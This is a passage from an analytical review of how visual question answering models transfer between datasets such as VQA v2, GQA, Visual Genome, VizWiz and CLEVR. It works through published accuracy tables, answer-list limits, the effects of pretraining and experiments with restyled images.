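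Both exceptions occur because the larger dataset offers more of the same material. Visual Genome contains Visual7W and has about ten times as many training questions, and VQA v2 extends VQA v1. Neither case therefore shows that a network has learned to generalize to a different dataset.

The 2017 decoy study gives a reason for caution about the first exception. There too, the network trained on Visual Genome beat the one trained on Visual7W by 6 points with rebuilt decoys. With Visual7W's original decoys, it lost by 5 points (60.5 against 65.7), so the ranking of the two networks depended on which wrong options were used.

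COCO-QA has the highest in-dataset score but is by far the worst dataset to train on for testing on any other. Its questions cover only four types and have one-word answers, so a network can do well on them without learning much that other datasets require. The rebuilt decoys also worked less well on COCO-QA, where a network given the image and the options but no question scored 60.7 percent. The procedure drew decoys from other questions about the same photograph and, when there were too few, took the rest from the ten most common answers. This probably happened often, because few COCO-QA photographs have several questions.

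### When the answer list comes from another dataset

Open-ended questions expose a difficulty in moving models between datasets that multiple-choice questions hide. Hu and colleagues trained ordinary classification models and tested them across datasets. On VQA v2, a model trained on that dataset scored 59.4 percent, while one trained on Visual7W scored 19.1 percent.

Most of that gap has little to do with vision. Training on Visual7W never rewarded the model for answering "yes" or "no", which are the answers to 37.6 percent of VQA v2's questions by Chao and colleagues' count (slightly below the 41 percent estimated earlier from published accuracies). On the remaining questions, the model scored 31.7 percent. If it had scored zero on yes/no questions, its overall score would be 0.624 × 31.7 = 19.8, close to the actual 19.1. A closely related network trained on VQA v2 got 79.0 percent on yes/no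 questions, which adds about 30 points to the overall score. Yes/no questions alone could therefore account for roughly three quarters of the gap.

The same limit appeared in the opposite direction, when the classification model was trained on VQA v2 and tested on Visual7W. It scored 25 percent, the same as guessing, on questions where none of the four options appeared in the training data.

### Retraining the same algorithm on each dataset

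Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2019), in *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models*, trained five leading algorithms and one of their own, RAMEN, separately on each of eight datasets, using the same image features throughout. This shows whether a design can learn both kinds of task, but not whether a model trained on one dataset can answer questions from another.

| Algorithm | VQA v2 | CLEVR | CLEVR-Humans, after training on CLEVR only |
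|---|---|---|---|
| BAN | 67.39 | 90.79 | 60.23 |
| RAMEN | 65.96 | 96.92 | 57.87 |
| UpDn | 64.55 | 80.04 | 54.51 |
| Relation Network | 60.96 | 95.97 | 57.65 |
| QCG | 57.08 | 46.73 | 28.12 |
| MAC | 54.35 | 98.00 | 50.20 |

BAN, UpDn and QCG were designed for photographs, while the Relation Network and MAC became known for their results on CLEVR's rendered shapes. MAC scored highest on CLEVR but lowest on VQA v2. UpDn, which had won the 2017 VQA challenge, scored 18 points lower than MAC on CLEVR. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that researchers had probably over-engineered some models to fit the biases of the datasets they first tested them on.

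Only two of their tests involved new data without retraining, and both used CLEVR's rendered shapes. In CLEVR-Humans, people wrote the questions. MAC scored 48 points lower there than on CLEVR and dropped from first place to fifth. Some of this loss may only mean that the human questions are harder, since nobody trained the algorithms on CLEVR-Humans for comparison. In the other test, which changes the combinations of shape and color, MAC fell from 98.04 to 90.41 and BAN from 92.50 to 79.48, so new wording apparently lowered scores far more than new combinations of familiar properties did.

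### Two newer models and a shared answer list

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues returned to testing models on datasets they had not been trained on, this time with open-ended questions and more varied images. They compared MAC with LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of paired images and text. They paired VQA v2 with each of four other datasets, then trained on one and tested on the other in both directions. To avoid mismatched answer lists, they had every model choose from the 1,000 most common answers across the five datasets.

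| Tested on | Trained on | MAC | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | GQA | 44.4 | 58.2 |
| GQA | VQA v2 | 32.0 | 50.5 |
| Visual Genome | Visual Genome | 33.3 | 41.0 |
| Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 26.2 | 36.7 |
| VQA Abstract | VQA Abstract | 48.3 | 56.3 |
| VQA Abstract | VQA v2 | 33.6 | 34.3 |
| CLEVR | CLEVR | 95.9 | 84.9 |
| CLEVR | VQA v2 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| VQA v2 | VQA v2 | 53.3 | 67.6 |
| VQA v2 | GQA | 35.6 | 51.5 |
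| VQA v2 | VQA Abstract | 31.7 | 34.6 |
| VQA v2 | CLEVR | 18.7 | 34.8 |
| VQA v2 | Visual Genome | 23.1 | 31.4 |

LXMERT's smallest gaps are on Visual Genome, at 4.3 points, and GQA, at 7.7. The GQA result is not a clean test of cross-dataset generalization because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, LXMERT's pretraining included data from both GQA and VQA v2. They call this data disjoint, presumably meaning that it doesn't overlap with the test questions, but the version labeled as trained on VQA v2 had still been trained on GQA's style of question. That could explain why, among models trained on VQA v2, LXMERT beats MAC by 18.5 points on GQA but by less than 2 on CLEVR and VQA Abstract. More general training on photographs could also explain this pattern.

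Sharing an answer list also doesn't ensure that a model learns to use every answer on it. A model trained on Visual Genome, which has no yes/no questions, has "yes" on its list but never learns to use it. CLEVR has only 28 answers, so a model trained on it gets no practice with the other 972 on the list. The list limits in-dataset scores as well. According to Hu and colleagues, even Visual Genome's own 1,000 most frequent answers cover just 61 percent of its questions, so LXMERT, which scored 41.0 there, could have scored about 61 at most.

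Many of these transfer scores are lower than those of baselines that ignore the image. On CLEVR, always giving the most common answer for the question type scores 41.8 percent, according to *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017). Both models trained on VQA v2 scored at least 10 points lower. On VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues' question-only network scored 43.01, higher than seven of the eight transferred models. On GQA, Hudson and Manning's blind model scored 41.07, above MAC's 32.0 but below LXMERT's 50.5.

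The models that scored below these baselines may still have understood something of the images. The baselines had learned how often each answer occurs in the dataset under test, information a transferred model had no access to. The comparison does show that familiarity with a dataset's answers usually helped scores more than any visual skill learned on another dataset.

VQA Abstract is the most informative of the four datasets paired with VQA v2, because its images are different but its questions and most common answers are nearly the same. A model that relied only on regularities in the questions and answers should therefore have transferred with little loss. But MAC lost 14.7 points on VQA Abstract and LXMERT lost 22.0, so both must have been using the images, and what they had learned from photographs did not work on clip art. Zhang and colleagues count this pair as the one case where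 MAC is more robust than LXMERT, because MAC keeps 70 percent of its in-dataset accuracy and LXMERT only 61. However, the two models score almost the same after transfer, 33.6 and 34.3, and LXMERT's drop is larger because its in-dataset accuracy was higher.

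## The 2022 study that tested pretrained models on every pair of datasets

Zhang and colleagues paired VQA v2 with each of four other datasets, but they did not test, for example, how well a model trained on Visual Genome answers questions from GQA. In the 2022 study cited earlier for its answer lists, Agrawal and colleagues tested models on every pair of four open-ended datasets.

By then, scores on VQA v2 were high enough that the problem could look nearly solved. People had scored 83.30 percent on VQA v1, and when Agrawal and colleagues presented their study, they reported that the best model scored 84.3 percent on VQA v2 as of March 2023. They asked whether models learn to answer any question about any image or learn only the dataset. A model that had learned the general task should lose little accuracy on questions from another dataset.

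### Two models, four datasets and 128 tests

Both models in the study are transformers pretrained on captioned images. ViLBERT, from 2019, has 240 million parameters and was pretrained on 3.3 million images. An object detector first picks out regions of the photograph, and the model then relates them to the words of the question. ALBEF, from 2021, has 450 million parameters, counting those in a slowly updated second copy that helps with training. It divides the photograph into a grid of patches instead of using a detector, and there are versions pretrained on 4 million and 14 million images. Both models were pretrained to predict hidden words in captions and whether a caption belonged to an image.

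Pretraining does not teach either model to answer questions, so Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned a classification version and a generative version of each model on VQA datasets. The classification versions' answer lists range from 1,533 entries for GQA to 3,449 for Visual Genome. The team also fine-tuned a copy of each version that had not been pretrained on captioned images. This made 128 experiments in total (2 models × 2 ways of answering × 2 pretraining conditions × 4 training sets × 4 test sets).

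| Dataset | Training questions | Test questions | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 443,757 | 214,354 | 89% |
| GQA | 943,000 | 132,062 | 81% |
| Visual Genome | 868,259 | 577,063 | 57% |
| VizWiz | 20,523 | 4,319 | 67% |

The test questions come from the datasets' public validation sets, because a private test set would not have allowed a detailed analysis of errors. Visual Genome has no official split, so the team put 60 percent of it in the training set and 40 percent in the test set, with no image appearing in both.

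### How to read the accuracy table

The table gives the percent accuracy of the generative ALBEF pretrained on 14 million images. Each row is a model trained on one dataset, each column is a test set, and the in-dataset scores are in bold.

| Trained on | VQA v2 | Visual Genome | GQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | **72.09** | 39.20 | 50.10 | 19.81 |
| Visual Genome | 33.39 | **44.55** | 23.64 | 12.25 |
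| GQA | 50.33 | 22.79 | **64.24** | 12.50 |
| VizWiz | 34.44 | 9.13 | 22.80 | **47.14** |

It is tempting to read along the top row. The model trained on VQA v2 scores 72.09 on its own dataset and 39.20 on Visual Genome, which looks like a collapse. But a model trained on Visual Genome itself gets only 44.55 there. The fall of 32.89 points therefore has two parts:

72.09 − 39.20 = (72.09 − 44.55) + (44.55 − 39.20) = 27.54 + 5.35.

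ALBEF scores 27.54 points lower on Visual Genome than on VQA v2 even when it is trained on the same dataset it is tested on. Visual Genome accepts only one answer per question, and 43 percent of its answers are longer than one word, so even a good model often misses the expected wording. Only the remaining 5.35 points, about a sixth of the fall, are a cross-dataset gap, which has to be measured by comparing scores on the same test set.

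On VizWiz, the model trained on VQA v2 scores 19.81, compared with 47.14 for the one trained on VizWiz, a gap of 27.33 points. On VQA v2, the model trained on VQA v2 scores 72.09 and the one trained on GQA scores 50.33, a gap of 21.76 points.

A gap in points can mislead when in-dataset accuracy differs between test sets. The model trained on GQA has a gap of 21.76 points on both VQA v2 and Visual Genome, but it keeps 70 percent of the in-dataset accuracy on VQA v2 and only 51 percent on Visual Genome. The next table therefore gives both the gap in points and the percentage of accuracy kept for the best transferred model on each test set.

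| Test set | Best other training set | Gap in points | Share of in-dataset accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 5.35 | 88% |
| GQA | VQA v2 | 14.14 | 78% |
| VQA v2 | GQA | 21.76 | 70% |
| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 27.33 | 42% |

The smallest gap depends on how the model produces its answers. When Agrawal and colleagues had ALBEF rank candidate answers instead of writing its own, no score in the table changed by more than 1.4 points, but the gap on Visual Genome shrank from 5.35 to 4.41 points. The larger gaps far exceed these changes, and the other versions of both models were also less accurate on every test set when trained on a different dataset.

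### The training set that transfers best

Training on VQA v2 is the best substitute for training on any of the other three datasets. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that this is because VQA v2 is the most diverse of the four. Size can't be the reason, because Visual Genome has almost twice as many training questions.

That diversity may lie partly in the kinds of question each dataset contains. Visual Genome has no yes/no questions and GQA does not test counting, while VQA v2 has plenty of both. If the model trained on Visual Genome got none of VQA v2's yes/no questions right (37.6 percent of the total), its overall score of 33.39 would correspond to about 54 percent on the other questions.

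The model trained on VizWiz scores 34.44 on VQA v2, slightly higher than the one trained on Visual Genome, which has 42 times as many training questions. VizWiz at least includes some yes/no questions. Agrawal and colleagues report that their ViLBERT models trained on VizWiz answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 35 percent of the questions in VQA v2, 39 percent in GQA and 65 percent in Visual Genome. Every question in those datasets has an answer, so all of these responses are wrong. This is probably the main reason ALBEF trained on VizWiz scores only 9.13 on Visual Genome, the lowest score in the table.

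Later work with more models and tasks also found VQA v2 to be a good training set. Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, fine-tuned four vision-language models on each of 23 tasks and tested them on 29. To compare tests with different scales, they computed

normalized transfer = (score after training on a given task − score before) / (best score on the test − score before).

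A value of 0 means the training did not help, and 1 means it helped as much as the best training set, which was usually the one from the same dataset as the test. VQA v2 ranked second among the training tasks by total normalized transfer, behind a multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge.

### Why VizWiz is the hardest test

Agrawal and colleagues report that the largest drops occurred on VizWiz. For the generative ALBEF, this depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of in-dataset accuracy. The models trained on Visual Genome and VizWiz both fall more than 40 points short of in-dataset accuracy on GQA, a larger gap than any on VizWiz. But no transferred model keeps half of the in-dataset accuracy on VizWiz, and the best one does worse there than on any other test set by either measure.

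VizWiz differs from the other datasets in its images, questions and answers. Many of its photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed. A spoken question may begin with "Hi" or "Okay", or may lack its opening words because the recording started late, as in "oven set to thanks?", a transcript quoted by Gurari and colleagues. About 21 percent of the questions require reading text. When the image doesn't contain the answer, the expected response is "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image", and training on VQA v2 does little to prepare a model to give these responses.

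That last difference accounts for much of the gap, at least in the original 2018 tests. Gurari and colleagues tested the same attention-based model on VizWiz, where it scored 14.5 percent when trained on VQA v2 and 46.9 percent when trained on VizWiz. They also broke the scores down by type of answer. Each type's contribution to the gap is its difference in accuracy multiplied by its share of the questions.

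| Correct answer | Share of questions | Trained on VQA v2 | Trained on VizWiz | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 7.1 | 80.2 | 25.3 points |
| Other | 58.9% | 15.5 | 27.4 | 7.0 points |
| Number | 1.7% | 6.8 | 21.8 | 0.3 points |
| Yes/no | 4.8% | 60.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 points |

More than three quarters of the gap came from questions where the right response was to decline to answer. Training on VizWiz made almost no difference on yes/no questions.

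Declining to answer at the right time takes some visual skill. When Gurari and colleagues trained separate models to predict which questions were unanswerable, one given only the image reached an average precision of 64, and adding the question raised it to 71.7. But a model can also decline too often. The ViLBERT models trained on VizWiz answered "unanswerable" or "unsuitable" to 64 percent of VizWiz's own questions. In the portion used for testing, only 1,382 of 4,319 questions, or 32 percent, are unanswerable, according to *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026).

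If ALBEF behaved like the 2018 model on unanswerable questions, those questions would account for about 23 points of its 27-point gap on VizWiz. This is a rough estimate, because Agrawal and colleagues do not report ALBEF's scores on unanswerable questions separately. It is also hard to reconcile with the 24-point gap that remained when they kept only questions whose answers are common in both training sets, unless "unanswerable" was often among the ten reference answers to those questions too.

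VizWiz nevertheless comes closer to real use than the other three datasets, because its questions come from people who needed the answers. More recent studies of blind and low-vision users show that photo quality still mattered for much larger models. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on naming the household products in 1,859 VizWiz photographs. The best, GPT-4.1, was right for 98 percent of the clear photographs, 75 percent of those with a problem such as blur or bad framing, and 69 percent of those with several. Training on VQA v2 or any other single dataset can't explain that drop, because the clear and flawed photographs show the same kind of object.

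Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people who used an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. The app answered 22.2 percent of their questions incorrectly and declined to answer 10.8 percent. Some errors were hard for the user to notice, such as a medication dose given as 200 mg instead of 100 mg. Newer models may well do better, but the study gives some idea of the harm a wrong answer can do outside a benchmark.

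### What went wrong in individual answers

Agrawal and colleagues also read through individual mistakes. For each pair of datasets, they found the 30 answers that contributed most to the drop in accuracy, leaving out any that were missing from the training data. They then examined randomly chosen failures involving those answers. Their examples come from the classification version of ViLBERT.

Models trained on other datasets lost the most accuracy on GQA when the correct answer was "yes", "no" or a direction such as "left". ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 was 24 points less accurate on questions with the answer "no" than ViLBERT trained on GQA. Many of these questions combine several conditions, as in "Are there both bison and zebras in the image?" or "Is the cheese to the right or to the left of the empty plate?" Typical VQA v2 questions with the same answers are simpler, such as "Is the TV turned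 on?" Agrawal and colleagues attribute the loss to poor reasoning. A preference for one answer probably does not explain it, because a model that answered "yes" too often would do better on questions where "yes" is correct, and accuracy fell on those too.

Other mistakes look like answer priors carried over from the training data. ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 often said "2" when the correct answer in Visual Genome was "1". When trained on Visual Genome, it sometimes answered "helmet" to "What is the skateboarder wearing to protect his head?" although the skateboarder's head was bare. The lists of the most damaging answers suggest that this mistake was part of a pattern. For models trained on Visual Genome and tested on VQA v2, "0" topped the list in all five versions examined, and "nothing" was among the top five in four of them. Visual Genome's question writers may have rarely asked about things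 that were not in the picture, which would have given models trained on their questions few examples of answers like these.

The study suggests that models overfit to the form of a question. In VQA v2, questions with the answer "chair" mostly ask what someone is sitting on, while in GQA they mostly begin "What kind of furniture is". ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 got 48 percent of the "chair" questions right in VQA v2 but 38 percent in GQA. GQA questions about dogs and cats usually contain the word "animal", whereas Visual Genome has questions such as "Who is holding the Frisbee?" ViLBERT trained on GQA was 47 percentage points less accurate on "dog" and 43 points less accurate on "cat" in Visual Genome than in GQA.

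These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because, like a row of the accuracy table, they compare one model's scores on different test sets. Visual Genome's dog questions may be harder for any model, and the study does not report how a model trained on Visual Genome scores on them.

Answers of the wrong kind are better evidence that form matters. When asked "Is the person who is cutting these carrots right handed or left handed?", ViLBERT trained on Visual Genome answered "woman". When asked whether there were more blue or black shirts, it answered "rolled up". Misreading the photograph would not produce these answers, which suggest that the model had not learned how to handle a question that offers two alternatives.

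The study doesn't explain why ViLBERT trained on GQA did poorly on simple color questions, such as the main color of a strawberry, even on GQA's own test questions. It also doesn't show how common each type of mistake was, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from reasoning, priors or question form.

### Whether the models learned only the benchmark

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that pretrained models largely learn the benchmark they are fine-tuned on rather than the general skill of answering questions about images. But they did not say in advance how large a drop in accuracy would suggest that a model lacks this skill. They describe even the smallest drop, on Visual Genome, as relatively large, though keeping 88 percent of the in-dataset accuracy could as easily count as successful transfer.

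Comparison with blind baselines also suggests that ALBEF learned something it could use on other datasets. It scored 50.10 on GQA after training on VQA v2, and 50.33 on VQA v2 after training on GQA. The blind models mentioned earlier, which used an older network but had trained on the test set's own dataset, scored 41.07 on GQA and 43.01 on VQA v2. ALBEF's other transfer scores on these two test sets are below the blind scores.

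Other features of the design make transfer look easier than it would be in practice. Every dataset except VizWiz shares photographs with the others. For example, a model trained on 60 percent of Visual Genome would probably have seen about 60 percent of the GQA test photographs, unless Agrawal and colleagues removed them, which they don't mention doing. ALBEF's pretraining also included captioned images from COCO and Visual Genome, and ViLBERT's object detector had trained on Visual Genome. The gap of 5.35 points therefore comes from a model that had already trained on Visual Genome's photographs, though not on its questions and answers. Transfer was worst on VizWiz, where both the photographs and the questions were new to the models.

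The study lacks a human comparison, which could make the models look better. The published human scores, such as 75 percent on VizWiz, measure how well annotators agree with others who followed the same instructions. The study did not test how a person used to VQA v2's style of answer would score on Visual Genome. There, the expected answer to "When was this photo taken?" may be "daytime", and a person who said "winter" would get no credit even if it was snowing. A careful person might easily lose 5 points this way, but losing 20 is less plausible. When Agrawal and colleagues had people judge the answers, the gaps narrowed but did not close.

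Huang and colleagues report an extreme example of how much a model's score depends on answering in the expected form. LLaVA, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, scored 3.27 percent on VQA v2 before any fine-tuning on it and 72.49 percent after training on a tenth of the data. Most of the gain presumably came from learning to answer in a word or two rather than from better visual understanding.

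Both models in the study are small by present standards, and Agrawal and colleagues list the modest pretraining as a limitation. Results for PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters, suggest that a stronger model does not necessarily have a smaller gap. On VQA v2, Huang and colleagues' PaliGemma scored 86.29 when trained on that dataset and 64.97 when trained on a tenth of GQA. Both scores are about 14 points higher than ALBEF's, but the 21.32-point gap between them is almost the same as ALBEF's.

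On VizWiz, the gap between training on VQA v2 and training on VizWiz itself was larger for PaliGemma than for ALBEF. PaliGemma trained on VQA v2 scored 22.92, only 3 points more than ALBEF had. *PaliGemma 2* (2024), which describes the next version of the model, reports that the original scored 73.7 after fine-tuning on VizWiz. The two scores may come from different sets of VizWiz questions, but that can't explain a gap of about 50 points. PaliGemma learned far more than ALBEF from VizWiz's own training data, but it did hardly any better than ALBEF when trained on VQA v2.

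Differences in training set size are another complication, since VizWiz has only 20,523 training questions and GQA has 943,000. Qi, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *DataProphet* by fine-tuning InternVL3-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples from each of 14 datasets in separate runs. Training on a test's own dataset still helped the most, but training on other datasets often helped too, and the type of task did not predict how much. After training on OCR-VQA, which asks about the text on book covers, the model's score rose by 17.88 percent on ScreenQA, another text-reading test, and by 21.74 percent on GeomVerse, which the researchers class as map understanding.

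Such gains strongly suggest that a model learns something beyond its benchmark, but some of them may not come from better visual understanding. Tiong and colleagues found that transfer depended surprisingly strongly on the average length of the answers in the training and test tasks, so a model may improve on a new test partly because it learned in training to write answers of about the right length.

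## Experiments that isolate the cause of the drop

Two VQA datasets usually differ in their images, questions and answers, so a cross-dataset performance gap doesn't show which difference caused it. To isolate the cause, researchers have limited the test to answers that both training sets contain, changed the look of the images while keeping the questions, or reworded the questions while keeping the images.

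### What an answer list allows

To measure how much a classification model loses when its list lacks the right answers, Agrawal and colleagues calculated the maximum achievable accuracy for each list and test set:

maximum achievable accuracy = average over test questions of max score(a),

where the maximum runs over the answers a on the list.

Suppose that seven of ten people describe a can as "chicken soup", two as "soup" and one as "food". If a model's answer list contains "soup" but not "chicken soup", its accuracy on this question can be at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. VQA v2's list covers 98 percent of the dataset's own questions but allows only 92.9 percent accuracy, because for some questions the best answer on the list is one that only a few annotators gave.

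| Test set | VQA v2 list | GQA list | Visual Genome list | VizWiz list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | **92.9** | 73.5 | 52.7 | 79.4 |
| GQA | 96.7 | **99.9** | 62.4 | 82.5 |
| Visual Genome | 65.1 | 44.8 | **74.2** | 40.9 |
| VizWiz | 43.6 | 36.6 | 32.3 | **86.2** |

Each row shows the highest score possible with each of the four answer lists on one test set. VQA v2's list allows a higher score on GQA than on VQA v2, because GQA has so few different answers. But the highest possible score with this list is 65.1 percent on Visual Genome and 43.6 percent on VizWiz, even if a model makes no mistakes in interpreting the photographs.

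Every classification model in the study scored at least 21.5 points below its maximum, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing answers are not the only problem. This gap is weak evidence by itself, because models also fall well short of their maximum on their own datasets. The classification version of ALBEF scores 70.3 on VQA v2, which is 76 percent of the 92.9 its answer list allows. At the same share of the 52.7 that Visual Genome's list allows, it would score about 40, so the list alone could account for a 30-point drop. But its actual score after training on Visual Genome is at most 31.2 (52.7 − 21.5), which leaves at least another 9 points to explain.

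### Questions whose answers both training sets contain

A more direct test drops the questions that a model had little chance of answering. For each pair of training sets, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the test questions whose answers were among the most frequent in both, and compared the two models on those questions.

They also did this for the generative models, which have no fixed list of answers but are unlikely to write one they rarely or never saw in training. The table compares the gaps, in points, for the generative ALBEF before and after the restriction.

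| Test set | Trained on | Gap, all questions | Gap, shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Visual Genome | 38.7 | 9.6 |
| VQA v2 | GQA | 21.8 | 15.1 |
| VQA v2 | VizWiz | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| GQA | VQA v2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| GQA | Visual Genome | 40.6 | 18.4 |
| GQA | VizWiz | 41.4 | 39.4 |
| Visual Genome | VQA v2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Visual Genome | GQA | 21.8 | 14.3 |
| Visual Genome | VizWiz | 35.4 | 45.1 |
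| VizWiz | VQA v2 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| VizWiz | GQA | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| VizWiz | Visual Genome | 34.9 | 28.4 |

Restricting the test to questions with shared answers matters most when a model trained on Visual Genome is tested on VQA v2. On all questions, it scores 33.39, while the model trained on VQA v2 scores 72.09. On the questions with shared answers, the scores are 55.64 and 65.20, so the gap falls from 38.7 points to 9.6.

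The missing answers account for even more of the original gap than these two figures suggest. If the transferred model got nothing right among the dropped questions, the questions that remain must be 33.39 / 55.64 = 60 percent of the total. The dropped 40 percent would then be mostly the yes/no questions, which make up 37.6 percent of VQA v2 and which Visual Genome lacks. The model trained on VQA v2 would have to score about 82 percent on them to reach its overall 72.09. The original gap therefore splits into

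0.60 × 9.6 + 0.40 × 82.4 = 5.7 + 33.0 = 38.7 points,

and about 85 percent of it comes from the dropped questions.

For the model trained on GQA, the gap in the same test falls only from 21.8 points to 15.1. GQA has plenty of yes/no questions, so its training data already includes VQA v2's most common answers. It has no counting questions, which probably explains some of the improvement, since the restriction would then remove many of VQA v2's number questions.

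For the model trained on VQA v2 and tested on VizWiz, removing the answers not covered by the VQA v2 list reduces the gap from 27.3 points to 23.9. This is only an eighth of the gap, even though VizWiz answers are the hardest to cover with another dataset's list. The gap barely changes for two other pairs, VQA v2 to GQA and VQA v2 to Visual Genome. How much the answer list matters therefore depends almost entirely on the pair of datasets.

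The restriction also changes which questions the models answer. The model trained on VQA v2 scores 72.09 on the full VQA v2 test, 65.20 on the questions whose answers also occur in Visual Genome's list and 78.03 on those whose answers occur in GQA's. Dropping yes/no questions makes the test harder, whereas dropping questions with rare answers makes it easier. The restricted gaps therefore come from tests of different difficulty, and the largest possible gap differs between them.

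When the model trained on VizWiz is tested on Visual Genome, dropping questions widens its gap with the in-dataset model from 35.4 to 45.1 points. Many of the dropped questions had long or unusual answers that even the in-dataset model seldom got right. Removing them raises the in-dataset model's accuracy from 44.55 to 66.20, but the transferred model's only from 9.13 to 21.13. As a share of in-dataset accuracy, however, the transferred model improves from 20 percent to 32 percent.

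### How often an answer appeared in training

An answer can be on both lists and still be much more common in one training set than in the other. Agrawal and colleagues therefore checked whether the models lost the most on answers they had seen less often. For each shared answer a, they computed

loss(a) = n(a) × (in-dataset accuracy on a − cross-dataset accuracy on a),

where n(a) is the number of test questions with that answer. They then took the share of in-dataset training questions with that answer and subtracted its share in the other training set.

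Agrawal and colleagues compared the two quantities using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the generative ALBEF, all 12 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.13 for the model trained on Visual Genome and tested on VizWiz to 0.55 for the model trained on VizWiz and tested on GQA. The other versions gave similar results, except that four of their correlations, all on VizWiz, were not statistically significant. They conclude that answer frequency contributes to the gap.

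This is probably true, but the calculation makes a positive correlation likely even if it isn't. An answer that is common in the test set is also common in the training set from the same dataset, so n(a) and the frequency difference tend to rise together. If "white" has 1,000 test questions and "beige" has 10, a 5-point drop in accuracy on both produces a loss 100 times as large for "white". The correlation could be positive even if accuracy fell equally for every answer. Leaving out n(a) would avoid this problem.

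### With and without pretraining on captioned images

If models transfer badly because a single VQA dataset covers too little of the world, pretraining on millions of captioned images should help. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by comparing each model with a copy that had skipped this pretraining. The copies' language components still started from BERT, and ALBEF's image component had already learned to classify photographs, so the comparison isolates what the models gained from training on images and text together.

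Pretraining raised accuracy for almost every combination of training and test set. With 4 million images, the median gain was 4.9 points for the generative version of ALBEF and 1.9 for the classification version. Going from 4 million to 14 million images added only 0.6 and 0.1 points, respectively, and lowered accuracy for some pairs.

Pretraining raises in-dataset accuracy too, so higher accuracy on a new dataset does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. The largest gains came on cross-dataset tests, for ViLBERT trained on VizWiz and tested on GQA, and for ALBEF trained on GQA and tested on VQA v2. On the VQA v2 test, however, pretraining helped ViLBERT more when it was trained on VQA v2 than when it was trained on some of the other datasets. Pretraining helped least with transfer to VizWiz, and it lowered accuracy for some models trained on VizWiz.

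The captions came with mostly ordinary web photographs, so they may have given the models little practice with the blurred close-ups in VizWiz. Captions also seem unlikely to teach a model to answer "unanswerable".

### Classification models against generative models

Agrawal and colleagues also report that generative models usually have smaller gaps than classification models, particularly for ALBEF. One obvious reason is that generative models are not limited to an answer list. Comparing the models on questions with shared answers largely removes this advantage, so it shows whether generative models transfer better for any other reason.

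The generative version of ALBEF has the smaller gap on those questions for 7 of the 12 dataset pairs, and it is more accurate after transfer for 11. The counts differ mainly because of VizWiz, where the generative version has larger gaps only because its in-dataset accuracy is higher by about 10 points or more.

The generative version of ViLBERT has the smaller gap for 6 of the 12 pairs, but the classification version is more accurate after transfer for 11 of them. For example, ViLBERT trained on VQA v2 scores 48.53 on GQA when it picks its answer from a list and 44.03 when it writes it.

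Generative models aren't limited to a fixed list of answers, but only ALBEF's generative version shows an advantage beyond that. This advantage may not come from generating the answer, because the generative version also has an additional six-layer transformer to produce it, whereas the classification version has only a two-layer classifier. Exact-match scoring, however, puts generative models at a disadvantage.

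### Changing only the look of the images

Comparing existing datasets can't fully separate the effects of changing the images and changing the questions, so Zhang and colleagues altered one at a time in CLEVR. They used a style-transfer network to give each image the texture of another picture. To keep questions about color valid, they kept the original colors and changed only the brightness. They also limited the strength of the style transfer and checked a small set of images by hand to make sure the colors were preserved and the answers were still correct.

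The experiment covered five models. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (NSCL) detects the objects in a scene, converts the question into a short program and runs the program on those objects. The Transparency by Design network (TbD) chains small modules that each perform one step, such as finding the red objects. The other three were MAC, LXMERT and the Relation Network. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

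| Model | Trained and tested on originals | Trained on originals, tested on restyled | Trained and tested on restyled | Gap on restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | 98.0 | 59.7 | 95.9 | 36.2 |
| MAC | 93.4 | 62.6 | 88.6 | 26.0 |
| LXMERT | 94.8 | 58.0 | 91.3 | 33.3 |
| Relation Network | 93.7 | 44.8 | 91.4 | 46.6 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 36.3 | 95.3 | 59.0 |

The models trained on restyled images score only 2 to 5 points lower than those trained and tested on the originals, so the restyled images still contain nearly everything needed to answer. The remaining 26 to 59 points of the drop are a true cross-dataset gap. Because the questions and answers are identical, what the models learned must depend on how the original images look.

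The evidence is mixed for Zhang and colleagues' argument that models that separate recognizing objects from reasoning about them, such as NSCL, cope better with a new style. On the images in the table, NSCL is less than 2 points ahead of LXMERT, which has no such separation. In a second set of tests with two styles, NSCL clearly leads on one, with 71.0 percent against 50.6 for LXMERT, but MAC, which partly separates the two steps, scores only 45.9.

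The result for TbD is also uncertain. The other four models score within 2 points of their table results on one of the styles in the second set of tests, which suggests that it is the same style as in the table. TbD scores 70.4 on that style but 36.3 in the table, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. TbD could therefore be either the least or the most robust of the five.

Restyling mattered much less for photographs. MAC's gaps on restyled versions of VQA v2 and GQA were 8.1 and 4.8 points, compared with 44.1 on CLEVR. Photographs already vary in lighting and texture, which may have prepared MAC for a new style. MAC may also have relied less on the photographs than on CLEVR's images, in which case changing their style would affect it less. It scored only 49.1 on the restyled VQA v2 even when trained on it, and the question-only network from 2016 scored 43.01 on the ordinary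 version.

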